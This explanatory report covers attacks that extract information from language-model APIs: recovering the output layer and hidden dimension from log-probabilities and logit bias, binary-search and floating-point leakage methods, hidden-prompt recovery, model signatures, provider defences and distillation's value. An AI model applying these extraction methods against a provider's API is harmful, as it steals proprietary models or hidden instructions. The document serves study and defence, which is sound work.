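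A customer could use the same approach to check whether a provider had changed a model without announcing it. If the probabilities for a fixed prompt change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained the earlier layers without changing the output layer. If the subspace changes as well, the output layer has changed. Finlayson and colleagues also think it may be possible to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small, low-rank correction to a matrix, but they didn't provide an efficient method. They proposed these checks but didn't test them on a live commercial API.

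The signature could also expose a company that sold access to someone else's open model under its own name, in breach of the licence. But the company could avoid detection with a little fine-tuning, which changes the subspace.

A customer who only wants to know whether something has changed can avoid the work of regularly collecting thousands of complete outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that requests a single output token and applies a statistical test to the average log-probability of each token. Averaging is necessary because log-probabilities usually vary between identical requests. If the test detects a change, the subspace could help to show whether it affected the output layer.

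### Numerical precision from 20 log-probabilities

Much less data can reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, listed for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues did this with the log-probabilities from a single API call.

Near 1, the 32-bit number format FP32 has steps of about 0.00000012, whereas the 16-bit format BF16 has steps of about 0.0078. If a model's logits are in BF16, they all fall on this coarser grid. The software then turns them into log-probabilities by subtracting a constant stored in FP32, which moves them off the grid. Because it subtracts the same constant from every logit, adding that constant to every log-probability must move them all back.

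BF16 can represent only 65,536 values. The attacker tries each of them as the first token's logit, which gives 65,536 candidates for the constant, and discards any candidate that doesn't make the other 19 logits BF16 values too. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the first three log-probabilities are about −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 turns them into 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594, which are all BF16 values, allowing for rounding errors. The attacker tests formats from coarsest to finest and reports FP32 if no coarser format fits.

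The researchers checked the method by rounding the logits of an open model, GPT-Neo-125M, to different formats. It was least reliable for very coarse formats, and misidentified one 8-bit format as another 11% of the time. They then tested commercial models and found FP32 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two Gemini 2.0 models, and BF16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The BF16 findings are more convincing, because 20 numbers are very unlikely to fit a coarse grid by accident. The method reports FP32 whenever no other format fits, so it would also report FP32 if a provider rescaled BF16 logits before computing the probabilities.

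Zhang and colleagues couldn't verify any of the commercial results and regard the leak as fairly minor. The format of the logits doesn't show how the provider stores the rest of the model. A provider can defeat the method by adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

The subspace signature is imperfect proof of origin because anyone who has recovered the subspace can invent outputs that lie in it. In the toy model, for example, a forger who knows the relation between "Canberra", "Sydney" and "banana" only has to choose numbers that satisfy it.

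*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a stricter property that comes from the normalisation layer. This layer gives the internal vectors a standard length, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. The output layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in more dimensions. If the toy model had a normalisation layer, its internal vectors would lie on a circle and its logits on an ellipse within the plane. Somebody who knows the ellipse could then check an output by reversing the stretching and seeing whether the result has the right length.

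The researchers tried this on outputs from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. To make the test harder, they first projected each model's outputs onto the other models' subspaces, which amounts to forging the simpler signature. The model that produced each output was still closer to it than the others were, by several orders of magnitude. This was also true when the alternative was an earlier version of OLMo 2 from near the end of training.

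An attacker has to work out the ellipsoid to forge this signature by any known method. Five points determine an ellipse on a plane, and an ellipsoid in h dimensions takes h(h + 3)/2, where h is the model's hidden dimension. Each point is a complete output, so a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million outputs. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. They extrapolated from their results to estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years with their software, but they warn against relying on an estimate so far beyond what they tested. They also can't rule out a faster method.

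In a legal dispute, a provider could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then judge whether a harmful output came from the provider's model. However, the user would need the log-probabilities as well as the text, and few APIs return them. A dishonest user could also splice together genuine outputs from different conversations. The researchers suggest keeping a record of all outputs, or checking whether each set of log-probabilities fits the text that supposedly came before it.

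Another signature needs only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. In the toy model, "Sydney" can never rank above both "Canberra" and "Melbourne", because its row lies on the line between theirs. Only 16 of the 120 possible orders of the five tokens can occur without ties. In real models, a far smaller share of orders can occur, so one sufficiently long ranking is almost certain to identify the model. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that constructing a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general solution. The proof concerns the worst case, and typical cases could be easier. In a small experiment, they fit up to about 50 rankings from a random matrix, but the fitted matrices couldn't produce any of the 2,000 other rankings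 they tested.

The same paper shows that token rankings can leak an approximation of the output layer even when a provider hides the probabilities. The researchers replaced each token's logit with its position in the ranking and applied the singular value decomposition as before. On Pythia-70M, this revealed the hidden dimension and a rough copy of the output layer, though the copy was much too inaccurate to forge the signature. The copy resembled the real output layer more closely than a sister model's did only when the rankings covered about 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens. Rankings of about 370 tokens were enough to tell the two models apart in half of the tests. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that a provider could choose a length between these, so that customers could identify the model but not copy its output layer.

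### What the attacker still lacks

An attacker can use the recovered layer to compute the internal vector that produced an output, up to the same unknown transformation. But computing the vector for a new prompt requires the earlier layers, so the attacker must query the API for each one.

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to even one more layer, because the method depends on the output layer being a plain matrix multiplication and the layers before it are non-linear. Older attacks recovered whole networks, but only small ones that used a very simple non-linear function. Many of those attacks relied on changing the input very slightly and watching how the output changed. This is impractical with a language model because its input consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed slightly. Commercial models are also far larger than those networks, and their APIs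 return rounded numbers.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer and left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does. A rival that wants the model's abilities still has to train a student model to reproduce them, and a recovered output layer may or may not make that easier.

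## How many more queries does recovery take when the interface is restricted?

To recover the whole output layer, an attacker needs complete logit vectors for about as many prompts as the model has hidden dimensions. Finding just the hidden dimension takes the same number of prompts, but only a few thousand logits from each. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, recovering the layer takes about 410 million logits (4,096 × 100,000) and finding the dimension takes about 17 million (4,096 × 4,096). Restricting the interface changes how many queries it takes to get each logit, but not these totals.

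If an API returned every logit, each query would supply 100,000 of them, and slightly more than 4,096 queries would be enough for either purpose. The practical methods all work with APIs that return less information.

### Five log-probabilities and a bias

When Carlini and colleagues ran their attack, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users bias up to 300 tokens per query. A large bias lifts an unlikely token into the top five. Results from different queries are hard to combine, because each bias changes the constant that separates the log-probabilities from the logits.

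The solution is to keep one token, the reference token, visible in every query. In the original toy model, the reference token was "Canberra", and a bias of 5 showed that the logit for "Melbourne" was 3 below the one for "Canberra". In another query, adding 10 to the logit for "banana" gives log-probabilities of −0.026 for "banana" and −4.026 for "Canberra". "Banana" is 4 above "Canberra" with the 10 added, so its original logit is 6 below. Since both logits are now measured relative to "Canberra", they can be compared, and the one for "banana" is 3 below the one for "Melbourne".

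In general, if y stands for a returned log-probability, z for a logit, R for the reference token and B for the bias on token i, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

When the interface returns five log-probabilities per query, one is for the reference token and four are for new tokens, so recovering each logit takes a quarter of a query.

An attacker can also skip the reference token and learn five logits per query. The biased tokens' probabilities add up to slightly less than 1, and the attacker can use the shortfall to work out how likely all the other tokens are in comparison. In practice the shortfall is often too small to measure. If the attacker adds 20 to the logit for "Melbourne", its log-probability becomes about −0.00000006, and an interface that rounds to six decimal places returns 0. Carlini and colleagues found that this method needed 0.64 queries per logit instead of the theoretical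 0.2, because they had to repeat queries with different biases. Finlayson and colleagues had the same problem and went back to using a reference token.

An attacker can recover more logits per query by making the model repeat a token. The attacker gives that token a very large bias, so that the model writes it over and over, and gives four others a slightly smaller bias that keeps them in the top five. Each repetition lengthens the text by one token and so acts as a new prompt, with new log-probabilities for the same four tokens. With ten repetitions, each logit takes 0.025 queries. Token use falls by less, from 2.25 tokens per logit without repetition to 0.45 with ten repetitions, given the seven tokens of overhead that Carlini and colleagues counted in every GPT-3.5-turbo query.

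Random variation between responses to identical requests further increases the number of queries. Finlayson and colleagues modelled OpenAI's API as several slightly different copies of the model, any of which might respond. They kept two unbiased tokens in each response because the difference between their log-probabilities identifies the copy. That leaves three places for new tokens, and the attacker has to wait for the right copy to respond. With four copies, they calculated that a complete output would take about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000, a query ratio of 5.3.

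### Only the top log-probability

A provider could return only one log-probability and allow only two bias values, 0 and −1. Carlini and colleagues considered this stricter than anything a provider would realistically offer, since an attacker can no longer raise an unlikely token's logit to get its log-probability returned. But lowering one token's logit makes all the others slightly more likely, including the top one.

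In the toy model, a bias of −1 on "Melbourne" raises the log-probability of "Canberra" from −0.351 to −0.328. If y is the top token's log-probability without the bias and y′ is its log-probability with it, the biased token's original probability is

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

For "Melbourne" this correctly gives 0.035. The method takes one query per logit, plus one unbiased query per prompt, but it is imprecise for unlikely tokens. The same bias on "banana" moves the log-probability of "Canberra" by only 0.001, and in a real vocabulary, applying it to a token with a probability of one in a billion would move it by less than a billionth.

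### A bias but no log-probabilities

If the interface returns only text, the attacker can still find how much bias a token needs to be chosen. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used this to recover complete probability distributions. They set the temperature to 0, so that the software always picked the token with the highest logit, and ran a binary search on the bias.

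Suppose the attacker knows that the logit for "Melbourne" is between 0 and 10 below the one for "Canberra". When the attacker adds a bias of 5 to "Melbourne", the model writes "Melbourne", so the gap is less than 5. With a bias of 2.5 it writes "Canberra", so the gap is more than 2.5. Biases of 3.75 and 3.125 produce "Melbourne", and 2.8125 produces "Canberra". After these five queries, the gap must lie between 2.8125 and 3.125, and each further query halves the range. Recovering the full distribution takes a number of queries equal to the size of the vocabulary times the number of bits of precision.

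Morris and colleagues wanted the distributions to recover hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company places before its customers' messages. They trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the next-token probabilities, and it recovered 27% of Llama-2 7B's prompts word for word. It performed poorly without almost the whole distribution, which suggests that the probabilities of very unlikely tokens carry information too.

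Carlini and colleagues sped up the search by biasing many tokens at once. The winning token's biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, so a query with 300 biased tokens gives 300 inequalities, which the attacker combines to narrow the range for each logit. Setting each bias to match the middle of the token's range reduced the number of queries per logit from 10 to 5.4. But each token then has an even chance of beating the reference token, so the reference token hardly ever wins, and tokens with wide ranges win too often. With lower biases that give each of the 300 tokens about a 2% chance of beating the reference token, all 301 win about equally often, and the attack needs 3.7 queries per logit.

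That leaves little room for improvement. Each query reveals which of 301 tokens scored highest, which gives at most about 8.2 bits of information. Determining a logit within a range of 100 to the accuracy of the best method takes about 24.6 bits, so each logit needs at least three queries. This calculation assumes that logits are spread evenly over the range. Real logits tend to cluster, so a method that exploited this could need fewer queries.

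The table gives results from tests in which Carlini and colleagues could compare the recovered logits with the true ones. The last column converts bits into an approximate error per logit, based on how they use bits to calculate the minimum.

| What the interface offers | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities and bias | Four tokens and a reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 | 0.0000001 |
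| Top five log-probabilities and bias | Five tokens, no reference token | 0.64 | 11.5 | 0.0003 |
| Top log-probability and bias | Change in the top token | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.015 |
| Bias only | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 | 0.007 |
| Bias only | Many tokens, middle of each range | 5.4 | 15.7 | 0.00002 |
| Bias only | Many tokens, equal chances of winning | 3.7 | 18.0 | 0.000004 |

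### Recovering the missing constant

All these methods recover only the differences between logits, which are all that can be recovered in exact arithmetic. But *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that rounding can reveal the logits themselves when the interface accepts a bias, even if it returns only the chosen token.

An attacker can work out an actual logit in at most 52 queries by repeating comparisons that exploit the uneven spacing of FP32 numbers, which are twice as far apart just above a power of two as just below it. Suppose one prompt's top two logits are 30 and 28, and another's are 29.875 and 27.875. The differences and the probabilities are the same for both prompts. If the attacker adds about 2 to the higher logit and about 4 to the lower one, the first pair lands on 32, where the spacing is coarse, and the second lands just below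 it, where the spacing is fine. With a carefully chosen bias, the two logits are equal after rounding in one case and clearly different in the other.

One actual logit per prompt is enough, because the differences supply all the others. For the 4,096 prompts in the example, that adds about 213,000 queries to the more than a billion already needed. Chen and Gong used the method to extract a small model's complete 512 × 64 output layer, up to the usual unknown transformation. Their tests used open models and open serving software. The basic method assumes that identical requests always produce identical logits, which wasn't true of OpenAI's API when Finlayson and colleagues studied it. A provider can block the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias.

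### Sampled text alone

Without a bias or log-probabilities, the attacker can only send the same prompt repeatedly and count the results. In n samples, a token with probability p turns up about np times, give or take the square root of np(1 − p). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the relative error, e. Solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p × e²).

Estimating a token probability of 0.01 with a relative error of 10% takes 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900 samples. A probability of 0.0001 takes about a million samples, and 0.000001 takes 100 million. A binary search would need at most a few dozen queries for any of these tokens, if the bias can go high enough.

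An advantage of sampling is that the same samples can be used to estimate every token's probability. But in a vocabulary of 100,000, the average probability is 0.00001, and estimating a probability that small to within 10% takes 10 million samples. Repeating this for 4,096 prompts takes about 41 billion. Most tokens are rarer than average, so their percentage errors would be larger. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so to match the error of the best bias-only method, an attacker would need about 7 quadrillion samples of each prompt for a token of average probability.

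Morris and colleagues compared binary search with sampling in a simulation using Llama-2. They judged the recovered probabilities by how well a second model could reconstruct the prompt from them. Binary search produced useful results with fewer queries, because sampling almost never turns up the unlikely tokens.

A higher temperature reduces the number of samples needed. In the toy model, measuring the logit for "banana" to within 0.1 takes about 57,000 samples. At a temperature of 2, it takes about 15,000, because "banana" appears more often, even though converting the result back to the original scale doubles the error. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and sampling settings could leak logits as well. If a provider cuts off the least likely tokens, as Anthropic does by fixing top_p, sampling will never reveal them. If it fixes the temperature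 at 0 and offers no logit bias, the attacker gets the same token every time.

### Totals and prices

The next table applies these figures to the model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The ratios are relative to five log-probabilities with a bias, because OpenAI offered that before it changed its API. All the totals are calculated. The ratios come from the measured queries per logit, except those for full logits and sampling, which are also calculated.

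| What the interface offers | Query ratio for the layer | Queries for the dimension | Queries for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | 1/25,000 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Top five log-probabilities and bias | 1 | 4.2 million | 102 million |
| Top log-probability and bias | 4 | 17 million | 410 million |
| Bias only, best method | 15 | 62 million | 1.5 billion |
| Bias only, binary search | 40 | 168 million | 4.1 billion |
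| Sampled text | 400, with an error of about 0.1 | Not calculated | 41 billion |

The methods don't reach the same precision, so these ratios understate the effect of the restrictions. Five more bits of precision from the best bias-only method would take at least 0.6 more queries per logit, which would raise its ratio from 15 to about 17. Binary search would need about 16 more queries per logit, which would raise its ratio from 40 to about 100.

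This also casts doubt on the estimate by Finlayson and colleagues that a binary search takes 800,000 calls per complete output. They multiplied 100,000 tokens by the logarithm of 100 million, the ratio of the largest possible bias to the permitted error. That gives 800,000 only if the logarithm is base 10. A binary search halves the range each time, so the base should be 2, which gives about 2.7 million calls. This is 106 times the 25,000 calls that their stable method takes with log-probabilities, rather than 32 times.

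Carlini and colleagues used the cheapest method, with four tokens and a reference token, on OpenAI's models. They reported these costs.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

Recovering the layers of Ada and Babbage cost less than $20 in total. The estimated cost for GPT-3.5-turbo in the paper's summary is under $2,000, but that is for the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much. Finlayson and colleagues calculated a price of $512 for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, assuming about $5 per million calls.

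### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

Carlini and colleagues discovered the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified the affected providers in December. After a standard 90-day disclosure period, Google limited API queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024.

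OpenAI changed its API so that the bias no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. If the toy model worked this way, adding 5 to "Melbourne" would make the model write "Melbourne", but the interface would still return −0.351 for "Canberra" and −1.351 for "Sydney". This blocks every method that reads biased log-probabilities, but not binary search, which uses only the token the model writes.

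The unbiased log-probabilities even help a little, because an attacker can use them to find a single token's true log-probability without measuring the rest of the vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering a bias, a way to always pick the top token, and that token's log-probability. If the top token, "Canberra", has a log-probability of −0.351 and the search shows that "Melbourne" needs a bias of 3 to match it, then the log-probability of "Melbourne" is −0.351 − 3 = −3.351.

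In measurements, the change raises the number of queries about 15-fold, though Carlini and colleagues describe the attack as ten times cheaper when bias and log-probabilities are available together. If costs also rose 15-fold, recovering the output layer would cost about $60 for Ada, $30,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and nearly $120,000 for the chat version. These sums would put off a curious researcher but not a large company. Time might be more of an obstacle, since at 10,000 queries a minute, the 102 million queries in the example would take a week and 1.5 billion would take 15 weeks.

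Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency, and they pointed out a way around it. Once someone has recovered the output layer, about 4,096 logits from a new prompt determine the other 96,000, because all the model's outputs lie in the same subspace. At 3.7 queries per logit, a complete output then takes about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000. The first recovery still takes as many queries as before, but one attacker could do it and publish the result for everyone else to use until the provider changed the layer.

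### Other defences

Carlini and colleagues considered several further defences, some of which Finlayson and colleagues also discussed. The table shows which routes each defence would close.

| Defence | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove log-probabilities | Methods that read biased log-probabilities | Binary search with a bias, sampling |
| Remove the logit bias | All the methods that use a bias | Sampling |
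| Replace the bias with a list of banned tokens | Lifting unlikely tokens | Working down from the top, if the list can be long |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Collecting enough logits from each prompt | Spreading queries over several accounts |
| Add noise to the logits | Accurate recovery, if there is enough noise | A less accurate copy |
| Change the model's final layers | Recovery of the dimension and the layer | Recovery of the probabilities |

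Removing the logit bias is the most effective change to the interface. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering complete outputs without it, and Carlini and colleagues noted that providers such as Anthropic, which had never offered it, were not vulnerable. But removing it takes away a tool that customers use to control what a model writes.

A list of banned tokens would keep some of that control. Whether it would prevent Carlini and colleagues' attack depends on how it is implemented, though they write that it would. If the toy interface returned two log-probabilities and the user banned "Sydney", it would show "Canberra" and "Melbourne" instead. With an unlimited list and five log-probabilities computed after the ban, an attacker could work through the entire vocabulary four tokens at a time, at the original rate of 0.25 queries per logit. A limit of 300 banned tokens would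 stop this after about 300 tokens, and computing the log-probabilities before the ban would stop it altogether.

To protect a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, a provider could allow about 800 biased queries per prompt. An attacker who learned five logits from each query would then have about 4,000, which is too few. The limit can't depend on the model's real hidden dimension, or an attacker could infer the dimension from it. The provider would also have to track prompts across all customers, because an attacker could open several accounts, and this tracking creates a privacy risk. The provider could instead use software to detect suspicious query patterns, but attackers have often evaded similar systems.

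Noise makes the recovered layer less accurate, but it also makes the log-probabilities less useful to other users. Carlini and colleagues assumed in their experiments with GPT-2, Ada and Babbage that the noise stayed the same whenever a user repeated a prompt. If each query had fresh noise instead, averaging 100 repetitions would reduce the noise by a factor of ten, at a query ratio of 100.

A provider can also disguise the hidden dimension after training by adding extra columns to the output layer and feeding them random numbers, which are too small to affect the model's answers noticeably but large enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. This misleads anyone estimating the model's size, but the real directions remain among the false ones.

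A more thorough solution is to replace the output layer with two matrices and a non-linear function between them, so that the logits no longer lie in a small subspace. The intermediate vector has to be longer than the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix would have more than 10 billion entries, compared with 410 million in the ordinary output layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest designs that avoid the small subspace in other ways, but the provider would have to train a new model. Even then, an attacker with a logit bias could still recover the probabilities for each prompt and use them as soft labels.

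## How much do log-probabilities help a student model?

Withholding log-probabilities hurts a copier only to the extent that a student model learns more from them than from text alone. The most detailed recent experiment on language models found a modest gain, which shrank as the amount of training text grew. A teacher's log-probabilities for text the student wrote seem to help considerably more, but closed interfaces generally don't provide them.

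### Two training losses

A training loss is a number that training reduces by adjusting the student's parameters. When the student learns from text, the usual loss at each position is the cross-entropy,

L = −log q(y),

where y is the token the teacher chose and q(y) is the student's probability for it. When the student learns from soft labels, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

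L = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ).

*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages this divergence over all the positions in a text.

In the Canberra example, the untrained student gives each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the cross-entropy is −log 0.25 = 1.39, and the student can reduce it to zero only by becoming certain of "Canberra". The KL divergence is 0.66 and reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

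With enough text, both losses lead to the same student. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains in its 2025 article *On-Policy Distillation* that text sampled from a teacher is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. The teacher writes "Sydney" 26% of the time, so a student that sees enough samples will learn that probability too.

Text is a much noisier signal, though. The soft label pushes the student's logit for "Sydney" up by 0.009 every time. A sampled token pushes it up by 0.75 if the teacher writes "Sydney" and down by 0.25 if it doesn't. These pushes also average 0.009 upwards, but it takes about 2,300 samples for the random error in that average to shrink to 0.009. Hinton and colleagues explain that less noise lets a student learn from fewer examples and take larger training steps.

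Log-probabilities help a student most when the teacher spreads probability over several plausible continuations. After "13 × 12 =", a good model gives "156" a probability close to 1, so training on its log-probabilities is almost the same as training on the chosen token.

### Early evidence

The first large estimates were for classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories and are far simpler than language models. In 2016, many commercial services returned a probability with each predicted category. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) compared how many queries it took to copy a model with and without those probabilities.

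The simplest target was a two-category logistic regression. With d input features, it has d + 1 parameters. Each returned probability gives one linear equation in those parameters, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. Without probabilities, the researchers had to search for inputs near the boundary between the two categories. The table shows the average number of queries.

| Target | With probabilities | With categories only | Query ratio |
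|---|---|---|---|
| Two-category linear model | 41 | 2,050 | 50 |
| Linear model with more categories | 260 | 26,000 | 100 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | At least 20 |

The neural-network ratio is a minimum because the two copies weren't equally good. The copy made with probabilities agreed with the target on more than 99.9% of test inputs, and the one made without them agreed on about 99%. The ratio for the two-category model also depends on how closely the copy must match the target. Without probabilities, 827 queries were enough to make a copy that agreed with the target on just over 99% of inputs, about 20 times as many as with probabilities.

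These ratios don't apply to language models. The researchers knew what type of model they were copying and could solve for its parameters, and even their neural networks had only 20 hidden units. Someone distilling a language model can't solve for its billions of parameters and doesn't need to recover them.

In a study of distillation, Hinton and colleagues trained a small student network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When they trained the same network with soft labels from a larger teacher network, it made 74 errors, close to the teacher's 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

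Their speech-recognition experiment is closer to a copier's problem because it limited the amount of data. A model trained on the full set of about 700 million examples classified 58.9% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. Training on only 3% of the examples gave 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft labels. A model trained on ordinary labels would therefore need between 3% and 100% of the data to reach 57.0%, so the query ratio is between 1 and 33. Two data sizes are too few to narrow the range further.

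### Full distributions, top tokens and text

A language model's vocabulary is much larger than a classifier's list of categories, so an interface will probably return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the benefit remains under this limit. They trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text. One student learned only from the text, while the others used the probabilities that a 3-billion-parameter teacher gave at each position.

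The table shows each student's cross-entropy on web text. The last column shows how far each student closed the gap between learning from text alone and learning from the full distribution.

| What the student learned from | Loss | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.81 | 0% |
| Top 5, all other tokens set to zero | 2.96 | −253% |
| Top 25, all other tokens set to zero | 2.82 | −21% |
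| Top 100, all other tokens set to zero | 2.77 | 55% |
| Top 5, remainder given to the next token in the text | 2.78 | 44% |
| Top 20, remainder given to the next token in the text | 2.76 | 73% |
| Top 100, remainder given to the next token in the text | 2.75 | 97% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | 2.75 | About 100% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 100% |

A few log-probabilities can be worse than none if the copier uses them carelessly. Suppose the toy interface returns only "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the copier treats the other tokens as impossible. The student then learns 0.731 for "Canberra" and 0.269 for "Sydney", both too high, and zero for "Melbourne". With a real vocabulary, nearly every token would wrongly get zero. The simple repair in the table gives the missing probability to the token that comes next in the text.

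By this measure, OpenAI's former limit of five log-probabilities would give a careful copier a little under half the benefit of the full distribution, and its current limit of 20 would give nearly three-quarters. But the whole benefit is fairly small. A drop in loss from 2.81 to 2.75 means the student gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. On a set of standard tests, the score rose from 40.4 to 42.1.

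Random draws work better than the top tokens because they include unlikely tokens in the right proportions. Even an average of 2.4 different tokens per position reduced the loss to 2.77. A copier without log-probabilities would need 1,000 requests to collect even one extra draw at each position in a 1,000-token text.

The advantage of soft labels also depends on how much text is available. When Anshumann and colleagues trained the small students on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the full-distribution and text-only students both reached a loss of 2.48. The full-distribution student still scored slightly higher on the standard tests, at 46.2 against 45.0. The text-only student must have reached a loss of 2.75 between 10 and 100 billion tokens, so the query ratio at that loss is below 10, but the results don't give a more exact figure.

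A larger student, with 3 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, still did better with the full distribution than with text alone at 100 billion tokens. Its loss was 2.34 rather than 2.37, and its test score was 57.5 rather than 55.6. A third student used the top 12 tokens without the repair. Its loss was much worse, at 2.50, but it still scored 56.6 on the tests, which suggests that judging by loss alone exaggerates the harm from cutting off the distribution.

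These experiments probably overstate what a copier would lose without log-probabilities. The text-only students trained on web pages, so they learned nothing from the teacher. A copier's text-only student would train on the teacher's own answers, which already contain much of what the teacher has learned. An experiment to isolate the value of the log-probabilities would have to train both students on the same teacher-written text.

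Soft labels can also do harm. *SMolLM* (2026) reports tests with very small models that write descriptions of molecules. A student trained on ordinary labels produced valid molecules 98.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for soft labels alone and 91.9% for an equal mix. An earlier version of the test seemed to show a benefit from soft labels, but only because the teacher's training had made its probabilities artificially even. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the models are so small and specialised that the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

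### Scoring the student's own text

All of these students learned from text written by others, but in use a student has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and errors can accumulate over a long answer.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher score text that the student wrote. For each token in the student's answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have given that token at that point. The token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

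If the untrained student in the Canberra example writes "Canberra", the reward is −0.351 + 1.386, or about 1.04. For "Sydney" it is 0.04, and for "banana" it is −4.96. On average, this procedure reduces the reverse KL divergence,

L = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log(q₂/p₂) + … + qₙ log(qₙ/pₙ).

The ordinary KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it barely penalises a student for overrating a token the teacher rates as unlikely, such as "banana". The reverse divergence weights tokens by the student's probability and penalises that mistake heavily. The student therefore tends to concentrate on answers the teacher would also give, instead of spreading its probability over everything the teacher might produce.

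Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores were lowest on the tokens that began the mistaken steps. The teacher did not penalize the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written. Reinforcement learning would usually have marked the whole attempt as a failure without showing where it went wrong.

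The company measured the savings on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on reasoning text for 400,000 prompts, which brought the score to 60%. It estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would take about 2 million prompts in total. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 further prompts. It used a ninth of the computing power that more fine-tuning would need if the fine-tuning data already existed, or about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write it.

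Because the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of prompts, we can also roughly estimate how many teacher queries each method needs. The student wrote four answers to each prompt, so the teacher scored about 308,000 texts. Further fine-tuning would have needed another 1.6 million teacher-written texts to reach the same score, about 5 times as many. If the first 400,000 teacher-written texts are counted for both methods, the totals are 2 million and 708,000, a ratio of about 3. Scoring a text also takes less compute than writing one, because the teacher can process a finished text in a single pass.

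The ratio is only a rough guide because the 2 million figure is an extrapolation and the fine-tuning text came from a different model, QwQ-32B. The on-policy teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B, but the company calculated the computing required as if it had used Qwen3-32B.

According to figures from the Qwen team, reinforcement learning raised a similar student from 55.0% to 67.6% on the same exam in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. In a separate test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation took seven to ten times fewer training steps and 50 to 100 times less computing power than reinforcement learning had. Some developers have adopted on-policy distillation for their own models, including Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5,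 according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Why closed interfaces block this method

On-policy distillation requires the teacher to score text that the customer supplies, but OpenAI's chat interface gives log-probabilities only for tokens that its own model writes. A limit of 20 log-probabilities per token isn't an obstacle, because the method needs only one.

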